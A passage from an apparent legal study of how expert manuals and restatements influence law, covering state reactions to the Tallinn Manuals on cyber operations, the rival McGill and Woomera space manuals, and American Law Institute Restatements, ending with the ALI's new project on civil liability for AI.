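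Britain supplied another example in October 2018, the month the article came out. Its National Cyber Security Centre blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of operations, which it said had been "conducted in flagrant violation of international law", but did not say which law. Mačák (2019), in *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand*, worked out what the government could have argued. The hackers had stolen emails from a British television station. Under the Tallinn commentary this was probably not a breach of sovereignty, because the station's systems seem to have kept working. They had also tried to get into the computers of the Foreign Office and a defence laboratory. If the aim was to change or delete data in a way that interfered with diplomacy or national defence, Britain could have relied on the Manual's rule against violating another state's sovereignty.

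But Britain had already rejected the rule that May, when the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in a speech that there was "no such rule as a matter of current international law". When the government became the victim five months later, it had already given up its most obvious legal argument.

Kubo Mačák, then at the University of Exeter, calls this the glass house dilemma. At sea, states have fairly stable interests. The great naval powers want freedom to sail, and coastal states want control of their waters. In cyberspace, the states best able to attack others also depend most on computers, so they want loose rules for their own operations and strict rules for everyone else's. Such a government has good reason to keep quiet about the law, so its silence does not show that it thinks the Tallinn rules are wrong.

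Evidence of this kind also misses any operation that a military lawyer, after reading the Manual, persuaded a commander to drop. Efrony and Shany could examine only operations that had become public. Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, says that the Manual's influence behind the scenes appears to have been even greater than its public influence, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

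Secrecy does less to explain why the victim states did not cite the rules. The US government had already publicly accused North Korea and Russia, and naming a rule would have revealed no further intelligence. It chose not to, and Efrony and Shany were right to count that choice against the view that states were already using the Tallinn rules. But they could not show that states had rejected the rules, because a government can decline to cite a rule without denying that it exists. Of the governments discussed here, only Britain had openly denied that a rule existed.

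Mačák's other point is that a manual can matter even when states reject it. He describes projects such as Tallinn as "norm-making laboratories". They give states a text to react to, and custom and treaty interpretation develop from those reactions. Wright's speech is an example, since without Rule 4 he would have had much less reason to announce that no such rule existed. Mačák also cites a precedent from 1997, three years after private experts finished the San Remo Manual, when the United States said in a case before the International Court of Justice that it regarded most of the manual as customary law.

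By 2019, several leaders had praised the Tallinn Manuals. Croatia's prime minister called the first manual a step in codifying cyber law, and the Dutch foreign minister spoke of a "roadmap". But praise is easy to give, and Mačák puts more weight on whether governments engage with the content. In 2019 it was too early to tell whether they would.

### The national positions

The joint responses that Efrony and Shany foresaw have become more common. After malware erased satellite modems across Europe hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than twenty governments publicly attributed the attack to Russia. Governments have also become much more willing to explain their view of the law. About 25 states had published a position by late 2022. Biggio and Kastelic count 36 positions by the end of 2025, 32 of which deal with the law of war. Khotcholava gave a figure of 37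 in 2026, which suggests slow growth since.

Two regional organisations also adopted common positions in 2024, first the African Union and then, on 18 November, the Council of the European Union. Völkerrechtsblog's *Divergent Digital Futures* (2025) compares the two texts. The African Union has 55 members and the European Union 27, so 82 states now have at least a collective position. The "fewer than one in five" figure therefore looks too pessimistic, but a text that dozens of governments must accept tends to be general, and many of these states have published nothing of their own. EU Cyber Direct's *European Approaches to the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* found that, as of April 2024, only 13 EU members had published their own positions.

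NATO shows the same pattern. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports on a survey by Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of the CCDCOE, and Karine Veersalu. At the beginning of 2026, 17 of the 32 allies had national positions and ten more were covered only by the EU text. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had neither. Kasper and Veersalu warn that the positions vary in detail and that a state's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

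At meetings that the Council of Europe has reported on, one official explained that a national position on how international law applies to cyber activities shows that a state "plays by the rules and expects others to do the same". Others saw it as a way to influence how states behave. The Exeter Centre for International Law's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* draws on discussions with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024.

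Lawyers mostly accept that such statements can be *opinio juris*. *Methodology of Identifying Customary International Law Applicable to Cyber Activities* agrees, but argues that for now lawyers still need to work from older custom that predates computer networks. The 36 positions are also not independent of one another. Biggio and Kastelic note that a state preparing a position tends to study those that others have published, so a reading that a few early states took from the Manual can spread to governments that never consulted it.

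Denmark's military manual, a French manual on military operations and an Australian strategy paper all cite the Manual, and the Dutch foreign ministry has referred to it several times. But citations are a poor measure of its influence, because France cites it partly to disagree and a government can follow a Tallinn rule without mentioning the book. A better test is to compare the experts' answers with what states have said since, as the table does for five questions. The first three rows draw on Kasper and Veersalu's survey and so cover only NATO allies. The last two use Biggio and Kastelic's counts of all published national positions.

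| Question | What the Tallinn experts said | What states have said since |
|---|---|---|
| Can a cyber operation breach sovereignty as a rule in its own right? | Yes, all agreed | Most allies say yes. Britain says no, with some support from the United States |
| Must a state act against harmful operations launched from its territory? | Yes, all agreed | Most allies say yes. Britain and the United States say this is not yet law |
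| Does a "use of force" depend on an operation's effects? | Yes, all agreed | All the allies' positions say yes |
| Is an operation an "attack" if it disables a system without physical damage? | The majority said only if parts need replacing | Of 24 states, 12 lean towards a broader reading, 6 towards a restrictive one and 6 take no clear side |
| Is data an "object"? | The majority said no | Of 11 states, 7 say yes, 2 say no and 2 are undecided |

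States have generally agreed with the experts where the experts were unanimous. On the two questions that divided the experts, more states have sided with the minority than with the majority. This is evidence against treating "the majority of the experts" as a forecast of where the law will settle, and the experts did not claim that it was one.

The rules that the Tallinn experts adopted unanimously were often general, though, so states can accept them while disagreeing about how they apply. For example, all the allies look at effects to decide what counts as a use of force. Many would include severe economic harm, but others have not said they would, and the Tallinn experts had left that question open.

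### Sovereignty as a test case

Schmitt calls sovereignty the clearest example of a manual leading states to acknowledge a rule, and the sequence of events supports him. Before the Manual's second edition, governments agreed that sovereignty mattered online, and a UN expert group had said in 2015 that principles flowing from it applied there. But they had not spelled out that a remote cyber operation could be unlawful simply because it violated sovereignty, even without force or coercion. The second edition stated that rule in 2017, and in 2018 Britain denied that it existed.

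Most states that have spoken since have agreed with the Manual that sovereignty is a rule states can break. By late 2022 they included Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Sweden, and they often repeated the experts' findings word for word. Britain restated its rejection in 2022, and the United States and Israel have been reluctant to commit. Thailand affirmed in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full to states' cyber activities, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

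Copied wording is good evidence of influence, because two foreign ministries are unlikely to choose the same tests by chance. But governments also had other reasons to move in this direction. Older cases on foreign ships and agents already pointed towards a rule, and after the attacks of 2016 and 2017 many governments wanted a legal complaint they could make about operations that hurt nobody. At most, the experts can fairly claim to have turned a familiar principle into something a foreign ministry could adopt, with reasons attached, and probably to have brought about agreement sooner.

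States still disagree about what the rule forbids. Kasper and Veersalu find that most NATO allies would see a breach where an operation causes substantial harm on another state's territory and none where the effects are negligible, with everything in between depending on the case. The Tallinn experts agreed on about as much. The African Union's common position goes much further, treating any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. On that view, Russia's theft of a television station's emails was a clear breach, and so is most electronic spying, including by states that now say they support the rule.

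*Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning* argues that Britain was wrong to deny that international law has a rule requiring states to respect each other's sovereignty, but that this rule is narrower than the one in the Manual. The paper reasons that international law first defines a sovereign state, and that duties towards such a state follow logically from the definition. This argument does not depend on how many governments accept the rule. If it is right, states that adopted the Tallinn version in the belief that it was already law were adopting something new.

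Russia and China have long argued for a strict idea of sovereignty online, largely so that they can reject foreign criticism of censorship as interference. European governments that endorse a general rule of sovereignty to complain about Russian hacking make that argument a little easier to defend. This is a reason to define the rule carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the rule exists.

### Which states back which reading of "attack"

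Biggio and Kastelic class six states as restrictive on the meaning of "attack" in wartime: Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand. Most of these states say only that a cyber operation must have effects like those of a conventional attack, which leaves some room to argue about whether a loss of function qualifies.

Israel is the most explicit about what counts as an attack. It requires death, injury or physical damage, and counts lost function only when physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it. Cutting the power at a military airfield is therefore an attack if the hackers expect an aircraft to crash as a result, but not if they expect the airfield only to lose power. New Zealand also counts a loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack" (one with ordinary weapons), which Biggio and Kastelic take to mean a permanent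 and irreversible loss.

The twelve states on the other side, which include Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Pakistan and Slovenia, also differ among themselves. France considers it enough that a system stops providing its intended service, even briefly and even if technicians can restore it. Germany includes harm to the information held on a system. Japan gives loss of function at a medical institution as an example, and Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify. Pakistan focuses on data that keeps critical infrastructure running.

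All the positions that Kasper and Veersalu examined agree that an attack is an operation expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, but they differ on what counts as "damage", even among NATO allies. If Britain and France planned a joint operation to shut down an enemy telephone network for a day without breaking anything, their published views would require French lawyers to assess proportionality but might not require British lawyers to do so. In practice, the allies would probably apply the stricter standard to the whole operation or have one of them carry it out.

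States are similarly divided over whether data is an object. Denmark and Israel hold, like the Tallinn majority, that it is not, though both accept that deleting data may still be an attack if people or physical things will foreseeably suffer. Seven states, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany, hold that it is. Eleven states are too few to readily support a customary rule, but these governments are describing what the law already requires, so Tallinn 3.0 will have to treat their view as more than an aspiration.

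Ukraine's defence ministry has been writing an internal Green Paper on the law of cyber operations to give Ukrainian units one consistent reference. The paper draws on Tallinn Manual 2.0 and on other states' published positions. It is not a national position, because it is internal. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, the head of the ministry's international law division, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026).

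Ukraine's Green Paper defines "attack" as the Tallinn majority did, or very nearly so. It counts death, injury and physical damage, and also a loss of function serious enough to require new physical components, which the majority had already included. Zavorotko says the Green Paper deliberately takes a middle course between a broader reading and the Tallinn majority, which Zavorotko describes as limiting the word to physical damage. The Manual has therefore had more influence on Ukraine's text than this account suggests, and the account also shows how easily even specialists can lose the details of a commentary.

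The ministry tested its definition on the December 2023 cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost service for two days. Bank terminals stopped working, as did some of the equipment that relays air-raid alerts. Initial estimates put the losses near 100 million dollars. Zavorotko concludes that the operation can plausibly count as an attack, and might then be a war crime if the attackers seriously breached the rules on targeting.

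Under the French reading, the Kyivstar operation easily counts as an attack, because the network stopped providing its service. Under the Green Paper's test, the answer depends on whether Kyivstar had to replace equipment or could reinstall its software, and Zavorotko does not say which. If the attackers could foresee that people would be killed because no siren had warned them, the operation was an attack under every reading, including Israel's, but that argument would need evidence about what the attackers knew. The case also supports the practical objection to the majority's test, that nobody may know in time what the repair will involve.

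### The Hague Process and the training courses

Deliberate outreach contributed to this uptake. The Dutch foreign ministry held consultations on the second edition, which became known as the Hague Process. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* describes one event where the drafters presented material from the unfinished book to an audience drawn mostly from outside NATO and the West. Mexico, Brazil, Switzerland, Sweden and Finland sent representatives.

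The meetings in The Hague gave the drafters early warning of objections and officials a sense of what to expect, but they did not produce consent. Britain took part and still publicly rejected Rule 4 about a year after publication, which confirms that silence at the meetings was little evidence of agreement.

Still, officials who took part in a consultation had already had to ask what their own government thought. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* treats the Tallinn processes as a case study of how an outside prompt can force a government to interpret the law and then affect the interpretation it reaches. A ministry with no position on sovereignty could leave the matter for years, but once it received a draft rule, it had to decide whether to respond or stay silent.

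The Netherlands also proposed a training programme, taking the idea from the Swiss-funded courses on the Harvard air warfare manual. Members of the expert group taught the first week-long courses to government officials around the world. Schmitt stresses that the instructors set out the possible interpretations and let officials decide which suited their country's interests, rather than promoting the Manual's conclusions. Canada, Singapore and Australia now also help to provide such training.

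The approach won the Manual credibility, and it is more honest than teaching contested points as settled. But a course can shape opinion without recommending an answer. An official who spends a week choosing between the Tallinn majority and minority views on "attack" will probably come home believing that these are the only choices, and will write a position in those terms. That may be why the published positions are so easy to sort into the Manual's categories. Advising governments to pick the reading that suits their interests also fits poorly with the aim of stating what the law is, because the law binds governments even when it harms their interests.

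### Russia and China

Russia and China dispute the manuals' premise that existing law is enough if experts explain it well. With several Central Asian states, they proposed a code of conduct for information security at the UN in 2011 and a revised one in 2015. Russia has called for a binding treaty. No NATO ally does so in its position, and several say expressly that existing law suffices.

Western governments objected mainly to the content of the code. It would have required states to cooperate against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough to cover much peaceful dissent, and the United States said that the code would only legitimise repression. Mačák doubted that a treaty was likely because the technology was changing too fast for states' interests to settle, and because compliance was hard to verify when it was hard to tell who had carried out an operation.

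Chinese officials have also objected that applying the law of war to cyberspace risks turning it into a battlefield. The first Tallinn Manual was especially open to this objection because it was a book on "cyber warfare" from a NATO-accredited centre. The NATO allies reply that applying humanitarian law neither legitimises conflict nor militarises cyberspace. Their argument is stronger, because refusing to apply the law of war to hackers would not have prevented the disruption of Ukraine's telephone network.

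The case for a treaty is harder to dismiss. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, a Russian journal article comparing Russian and Western approaches, finds that the field is only partially regulated and has no established criteria for an "attack" or a "use of force". It also notes that many operations disable systems without destroying anything, the problem that divided the Tallinn experts. The Russian and Western approaches differ over the remedy. A treaty could settle the meaning of "attack" for its parties, which no group of experts can do, but Russia's operations against Ukraine give other governments little reason to expect Russia to comply with one.

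The two countries have nonetheless had some success in moving the discussion. In 2017 a UN group of government experts, a small body that Russia regarded as dominated by the West, failed to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations. Russia then started a working group open to all UN members. When it finished in July 2025, the application of international law was still among its most disputed subjects, and its final report did little more than note that more states had published their views. A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026.

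## Two rival manuals on military uses of space

Military activities in space are covered by two expert manuals, whereas governments arguing about cyber operations had one to react to. A single group of experts began the work in 2016 and split less than two years later. One part produced Jakhu and Freeland's *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (2022), and the other produced the Woomera Manual (2024). Both sets of editors say they have stated only the law as it is.

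Unlike the Tallinn experts, space lawyers had treaties on their subject. The most important is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It opens space to every state, forbids placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit and bars military bases from the Moon. David Koplow, one of Woomera's editors, points out in *In the Woomera Manual, International Law Meets Military Space Activities*, published by Just Security, that no new multilateral space treaty has taken effect in four decades. Armed forces have meanwhile come to depend on satellites. In the current war, Ukraine relies on commercial satellite internet, which Russia tries to jam.

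### One project becomes two

McGill University in Montreal and the University of Adelaide founded the project together, according to Secure World Foundation's *First MILAMOS Workshop in Adelaide, Australia, Discusses International Law* (2017), and the University of Exeter joined them. They called it MILAMOS, after the planned title. The two sides now date its beginnings differently. McGill says it conceived the project and launched it in May 2016, whereas UNSW's *War in space governing the final frontier* (2024) traces the Woomera Manual to a master's thesis that Duncan Blake wrote in 2013. Both may be right, since Western Sydney University's *Research partnership to develop a Manual on International Law* lists Blake as an investigator on the original Canadian research grant, alongside people who later worked on the McGill Manual.

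More than 50 people came to the first drafting workshop, in Adelaide in February 2017, and the organisers expected the manual to contain 150 to 250 rules covering peacetime, periods of tension and war. After the third workshop, at the US Air Force Academy in October, McGill reported that it was difficult to make the manual both relevant to practitioners in the field and accessible to a broader audience.

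In February 2018 McGill announced that Adelaide and Exeter had "recently elected to conclude their participation". It gave no reason, but in the same announcement it stressed that the manual was never meant only for military operators "in the field" and said it was seeking partners from China, Russia and other non-Western states. It also promised strict budgets and smaller working groups. The announcement reads like one side of an argument about whom the manual was for, and perhaps about money.

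Schmitt, who left with the Woomera group, explains the split more bluntly. He writes for the Lieber Institute that some members, himself included, "felt that others were insufficiently objective", and he uses the split as his main example of bias in expert groups. He names nobody and cites no biased draft. The McGill Manual's list of 20 core legal experts does not suggest a group hostile to armed forces. It includes three US Air Force officers, a French officer and a German defence ministry lawyer, as well as four specialists from China and Russia. But the list leaves out everyone who withdrew, so an outsider cannot tell who disagreed with whom in 2017.

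A difference in outlook is easier to document. While the project was still joint, *The Manual of International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (Stephens and de Zwart, 2017) described warfare in space as "both foreseeable and potentially highly damaging". The McGill Manual opens with "Conflict in outer space is not inevitable". The two statements are compatible, but a lawyer who expects a war wants rules for fighting it, while one who hopes to prevent it wants rules that restrain governments. Either aim can influence how a lawyer reads an unclear treaty.

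Adelaide and Exeter continued with the University of Nebraska and UNSW Canberra, and named their manual after Woomera, an Australian rocket range. Australia's grants register, GrantConnect, describes the Woomera project as "previously known as" MILAMOS, the name McGill was still using.

McGill's project then became narrower. Its 2018 plan still promised rules for armed conflict, but McGill University's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (2021), a description of the project, limited the manual to peacetime, "including challenges to peace". McGill presented this as the original proposal and did not explain the change. One likely reason is that a group with more Chinese and Russian members would have found it harder to agree on rules for war. When a McGill expert presented the project in Moscow in March 2018, some participants argued that space must stay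 peaceful, so there was no point in asking how the law of war applies there. Cassandra Steer, in *The Woomera Manual*, discusses whether such a manual legitimises space warfare or restrains it. Woomera's editors say the law of war limits fighting without approving of it.

### The two texts

| | McGill Manual | Woomera Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2022, rules only | 2024, rules with commentary |
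| Sponsors | McGill, with the University of Cologne as partner | Adelaide, Exeter, Nebraska and UNSW Canberra |
| Experts | 20 core legal experts, more than 80 people in all | 28 core experts, 5 associate experts and 17 peer reviewers |
| Rules | 52 | 48 |
| Scope | Peace and periods of tension | Peace, periods of tension and war |
| Governments | Observers at drafting meetings, and events after publication | 24 states commented on a full draft |

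Defence money supported both projects. Canada's defence department was one of McGill's major funders, and the Australian grant to Woomera was for defence research and policy.

McGill's experts adopted their rules by consensus over eight plenary meetings. They promised a second volume with the commentary, first for 2022 and then for the end of 2023. Richard (2025), in *Ted Richard reviews "The Woomera Manual"*, noted that it had not come out, and McGill's project page announces only the rules. The missing commentary is a serious gap because many of the rules are too general to use alone. Under Rule 149, for example, states are to carry out close approaches to other satellites "in accordance with international law". The group reached no consensus on three subjects: protecting the environment, dazzling satellites with lasers, and interfering with satellite navigation.

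The Tallinn commentary records majorities and minorities where its experts disagreed, but Koplow says that Woomera's experts did not "vote" on the law. Woomera's editors looked instead at what states had said, done and left unsaid, and left a question open if they found too little evidence. For instance, several states have destroyed satellites in weapons tests and scattered debris. Other governments called some tests dangerous and irresponsible but did not say they breached the Outer Space Treaty, so the editors drew no legal standard from them. Richard, a US Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considers this candour the manual's great strength.

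A drawback of the method is that a reader cannot see where the experts disagreed. The workshops produced first drafts, but the editorial board did most of the finalising, according to the University of Adelaide's *Drafting The Woomera Manual*. Koplow, who helped to edit the manual, argued in 2022 that American reliance on commercial satellites for military purposes violates the principle of distinction. Richard was surprised that the manual does not mention this dispute. Leaving out an editor's own theory shows discipline, but a legal adviser would want to know that the dispute exists.

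Woomera consulted governments more thoroughly than McGill did. The Dutch government circulated a draft in early 2022, and 24 states spent two days discussing it in The Hague that June. They were not asked to approve it, but their comments led to several more months of revision. McGill had let officials from Japan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere observe its drafting meetings, and it invited public comments after publishing the rules, when only the commentary could still change.

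### What "peaceful purposes" allows

The Outer Space Treaty's preamble uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" for space as a whole, but among its binding articles the phrase appears only in Article IV, which reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes* explains that some scholars take "peaceful" to mean merely non-aggressive, while others think it must require more than the general ban on force.

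Rule 119 of the McGill Manual repeats the treaty's language and adds that humankind's common interest in peaceful use "encompasses all space activities, including military space activities". The rule does not define "peaceful", but the experts cannot have taken it to mean "non-military", because Rule 118 gives states the freedom to use space for military activities. The Woomera Manual's editors state directly in Rule 3 that "peaceful" does not mean "non-military". Study notes on the manual, *The Woomera Manual on the International Law of Military Space Operations*, summarise their reading as "non-aggressive rather than non-military". Both manuals therefore allow an army to operate a spy satellite.

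The two manuals differ more on military activity on the Moon. Article IV forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. Woomera's editors, according to the same notes, reject any wider ban. McGill's Rule 119 says "military activities thereon are forbidden as provided in the Outer Space Treaty". If an air force sent a small rover to photograph a rival's lunar station, Woomera would probably allow it, since the rover is neither a base nor a weapon. The first half of McGill's sentence would forbid it, but the words "as provided in" may limit the ban to the treaty's list. The missing commentary would presumably have shown which reading the experts intended.

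### When interference is unlawful, and when it is force

In a tense stand-off without fighting, one state might jam a commercial satellite that carries its rival's communications. Under McGill's Rule 143, states "must refrain from intentionally causing harmful interference to communications" by jamming. However, the rule leaves intact a provision in the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, that gives states "entire freedom" over military radio installations. The rule does not make clear whether the ban still applies to a jammer that belongs to the army.

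The Woomera Manual distinguishes the Outer Space Treaty from the telecommunication rules. The treaty requires a state that expects to cause harmful interference to consult other states first, but it does not ban all such interference. The telecommunication rules do prohibit harmful radio interference, but they are narrower in scope. The two manuals are therefore fairly close on ordinary jamming.

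The two manuals come closest to conflict over the signals used to track and control satellites. McGill's Rule 144 requires states to "refrain from interfering with" these signals, even for military satellites, and contains no exception. If the Outer Space Treaty requires only consultation, as Woomera's editors hold, such a broad ban needs another legal source. McGill's experts may have had one in mind, such as the telecommunication rules or each state's authority over its own satellites, but the rule does not identify it. Even so, Breaking Defense's *New legal manual on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022) says in a picture caption that legal scholars agree that international law prohibits jamming and hacking satellites in peacetime.

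Whether interference is a use of force matters more, because it helps determine how the victim may respond. McGill's Rule 151 repeats the UN Charter's ban on force without applying it to satellites. At a 2023 conference on the manual in Berlin, officials and experts were still discussing what counts as a use of force. Dale Stephens and Joanna Jarose explain in the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024) that Woomera's editors consider jamming unlikely to be a use of force, because in more than sixty years no state has claimed that jamming its satellite was one. The editors make an exception for early-warning satellites, which detect missile launches, because states have treated these differently.

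The conclusion is reasonable, but much of the evidence for it is governments' silence. Koplow concedes that diplomacy and secrecy often stop governments from explaining their reactions, and a government that hides the jamming of its satellites will not complain about it in legal terms. The conclusion also fits a little awkwardly with the manual's treatment of cyber operations, where the editors note that some states would count a loss of function as force. On that view, hackers who shut down a satellite for a day might be using force, even though jamming with the same effect would not be.

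Woomera's editors were less restrained about private companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, and McGill's Rule 130 repeats this without limits. Stephens and Jarose acknowledge that the article is broad and that space lawyers have traditionally applied it without restriction. The Woomera Manual nevertheless does not apply it to questions of force and armed attack, so that a company cannot bring its country into a war by its own decision. The limit is sensible, but it looks more like a choice between readings than a statement of settled law.

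### Contact with governments, but little sign of reliance

Officials have taken an interest in both texts. In April 2023 France's Space Command sent McGill's editors a dozen questions about the rules, including some on self-defence and the duty of "due regard" for other states' interests. Two months later the German defence ministry hosted the Berlin conference, with participants from 11 states. McGill had also presented its work to a UN working group on space threats. In The Hague, several governments praised Woomera's editors for not inventing answers where there was no state practice.

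These contacts show that governments read the manuals, but they don't show that governments rely on them. The entries on McGill's news page run to early 2024 and include even a lunch with Japan's consul general, but none records a government adopting a rule. Schmitt's 2024 survey of governments that cite expert manuals names none that cites either space manual, though the Woomera Manual had only just come out.

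Richard, then the senior lawyer at the US Space Operations Command, called Woomera "essential reading" but warned that a manual's rule matters to a government lawyer only if that lawyer's state accepts it. Woomera's editors, for example, doubt that the broader American category of "war-sustaining" targets fits the treaty definition of a military objective. They also exclude economic advantage when weighing an attack against civilian harm. American commanders would therefore have official reasons to depart from the manual in a war.

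### What a second text does to the first

In a 2021 description, McGill called for "a single, independent, international, neutral and objective document". The University of Adelaide said that the Woomera Manual would become "the definitive document". Having two manuals makes both goals less believable, much as the Newport Manual ended the San Remo Manual's position as the common view of naval lawyers. If two expert groups claim to report existing law and their reports differ, either one group is mistaken or the law is unsettled and both should have left the point open. A government can now also choose whichever manual suits it.

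The split also makes agreement within each group weaker evidence, because people who doubted the others' objectivity have left. Neither published text shows what the two sides disagreed about.

Where the manuals agree, they give a lawyer better evidence than either does alone. Two groups that had fallen out both concluded that armed forces may use space, and that the treaty's stricter limits apply to the Moon and to weapons of mass destruction. The groups are not fully independent, since they shared 18 months of drafting, but any shared mistake would have had to go unnoticed through years of separate work and two sets of reviewers.

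## The American Law Institute and civil liability for AI

Experts wrote the military manuals for governments, which could ignore them. The word "restatement" comes from American private law. The main readers of restatements there are judges, who can turn a sentence from one into law by applying it in a case. Much American law on accidents, contracts and property is common law, which courts develop case by case, and each state has its own version. A group of lawyers founded the American Law Institute (ALI) in 1923 because they thought this law had become too uncertain and complicated.

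### How the ALI works

The ALI has up to 3,000 regular members, who are judges, practising lawyers and professors. It produces three kinds of text for different readers (American Law Institute, 2025). Model Codes are draft statutes for legislatures. Principles are mostly advice for legislatures, public agencies and private organisations. Restatements are for courts and set out the common law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court".

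The second half of that phrase gives the ALI more freedom than the military experts claimed for themselves. Feinman (2021), in *A User's Guide to the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance*, lists four things ALI drafters weigh: the rule most courts follow, the direction of recent decisions, the rule that fits best with the rest of the law, and the rule that would work best. They give the majority rule great weight but do not always adopt it.

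The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes how the institute approves its texts. Professors called Reporters write a Preliminary Draft. Advisers, whom the Director picks for their expertise, and interested members comment on it. The Council, the governing body, then either returns the revised draft or sends it to the members, who vote at the annual meeting each May. A text represents the institute's position only after both the Council and the members approve it. The members sometimes refuse to approve part of a draft. In May 2026, they approved most of a draft on corporate governance but sent one section back for revision, according to the *ALI Reporter* (2026).

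A Restatement does not bind courts on its own. A judge may follow one if its reasoning is convincing and no statute or higher court has settled the point, and a section becomes law in a state when that state's supreme court adopts it. Hawaii's supreme court has already adopted the punitive damages standards from a Restatement that the Institute's members finished approving only in May 2026. Balganesh (2022), in *Relying on Restatements*, argues that the statute-like wording of Restatements tempts courts to rely on the text in ways that unwittingly limit their own power to develop the law.

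### Section 402A and defective products

Before the 1960s, someone hurt by a faulty product usually had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, or rely on a warranty. In 1963 California's supreme court held in a power-tool case that a manufacturer could be liable for a defect without proof of carelessness or a warranty. Two years later the ALI published section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. (Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue.) Under section 402A, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took every possible care, a rule known as strict liability.

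Only a few states had accepted such a rule by 1965, but others soon did. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin, the state's supreme court adopted section 402A in 1967 and two of its official comments in 1975. The bar writes that the section "spread like wildfire from state to state" until the mid-1980s. Nearly every state eventually adopted some version of it.

According to one explanation by the scholar George Priest, summarised by the law professor Pushaw, leading legal thinkers had by then come to agree that businesses should bear the cost of injuries from their products, because they could spread it among their customers. The ALI therefore wrote down a rule that many influential lawyers already wanted, and the courts had the power to make it law. Section 402A was a great success, but it did not accurately describe the law in most states in 1965.

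The resulting case law was so large that in the 1990s the ALI replaced section 402A, which was about 14 pages long, with a product liability Restatement of more than 300 pages. The new text narrowed strict liability. As FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains, it treats a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. States were again free to follow the new text or not.

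### The liability insurance dispute

In 2010 the ALI began drafting Principles on liability insurance, which pays when someone sues the policyholder. In 2014, after members had approved 34 sections, more than half of the project, the ALI decided to turn it into a Restatement. It discarded those votes and reviewed the sections again. But the Reporters had first drafted the sections when they were free to recommend new rules, and insurers objected that many of those recommendations remained.

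Suppose an insurer pays for a shopkeeper's defence against a lawsuit while doubting that the policy covers it, and a court later decides that it does not. A slight majority of courts thought the shopkeeper should repay the legal fees, unless the policy provided otherwise. The Restatement adopted the opposite rule, while disclosing that it was the minority view. Schwartz and Appel, in *Restating or Reshaping the Law?*, accept that a Restatement may include minority rules, but object that those in this one nearly always increased insurers' costs. Both are defence lawyers who took part in the project as ALI members.

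Feinman replies that the majority rule is often hard to identify. Some states require an insurer deciding whether to settle a claim to give the policyholder's interests equal weight with its own. Others require it to decide as if the policy had no upper limit. Thirteen states use only the first test, eight use only the second, and nine to eleven combine them. Either test can be called the majority rule, depending on how one counts the mixed states. This answer is fair on settlement but weaker on legal fees, where the Reporters knew the majority rule and rejected it.

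Insurers had seats among the Advisers and won concessions, including a one-year delay and a more conventional rule on interpreting policies. They and their allies still took their opposition to state governments. Six governors wrote to the ALI in protest. In 2018 Ohio's legislature declared that the Restatement was not the state's public policy and was "not an appropriate subject of notice" (Ohio Revised Code, *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance*). Michigan, North Dakota and Arkansas passed similar laws, and in 2019 Texas passed a law stating that none of the ALI's Restatements "are controlling" in its courts. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, no state had previously legislated against an entire Restatement in the ALI's 95 years.

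The governors' accusation that the ALI was usurping the states' authority makes little sense, because a private body cannot make law and a legislature can overrule any court that follows the ALI. The stronger complaint is about the name "Restatement". Judges give a Restatement extra weight because they expect it to describe the law, but Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court had warned in 2015 that modern Restatements instead set out aspirations for the law.

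The statutes did less damage to the Restatement than the insurers may have hoped. In the American Law Institute's *The Restatement of Liability Insurance in the Courts* (2021), its Director counted more than 50 cases citing the Restatement. Federal courts in Wisconsin, Georgia and Indiana followed the rule on legal fees. Nevada's supreme court rejected that rule because Nevada treats insurance policies like other contracts, but it had earlier followed a different section, on damages, for the same reason. The Texas Supreme Court cited the Restatement with approval despite the 2019 law. The ALI had failed to produce an account of the law that all sides accepted, but judges still found the Restatement useful as a guide to the arguments.

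### The AI project

The Council of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The Reporters are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who joined later. The ALI's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) limits the work to bodily injury and property damage. Other ALI projects deal with copyright, defamation and privacy.

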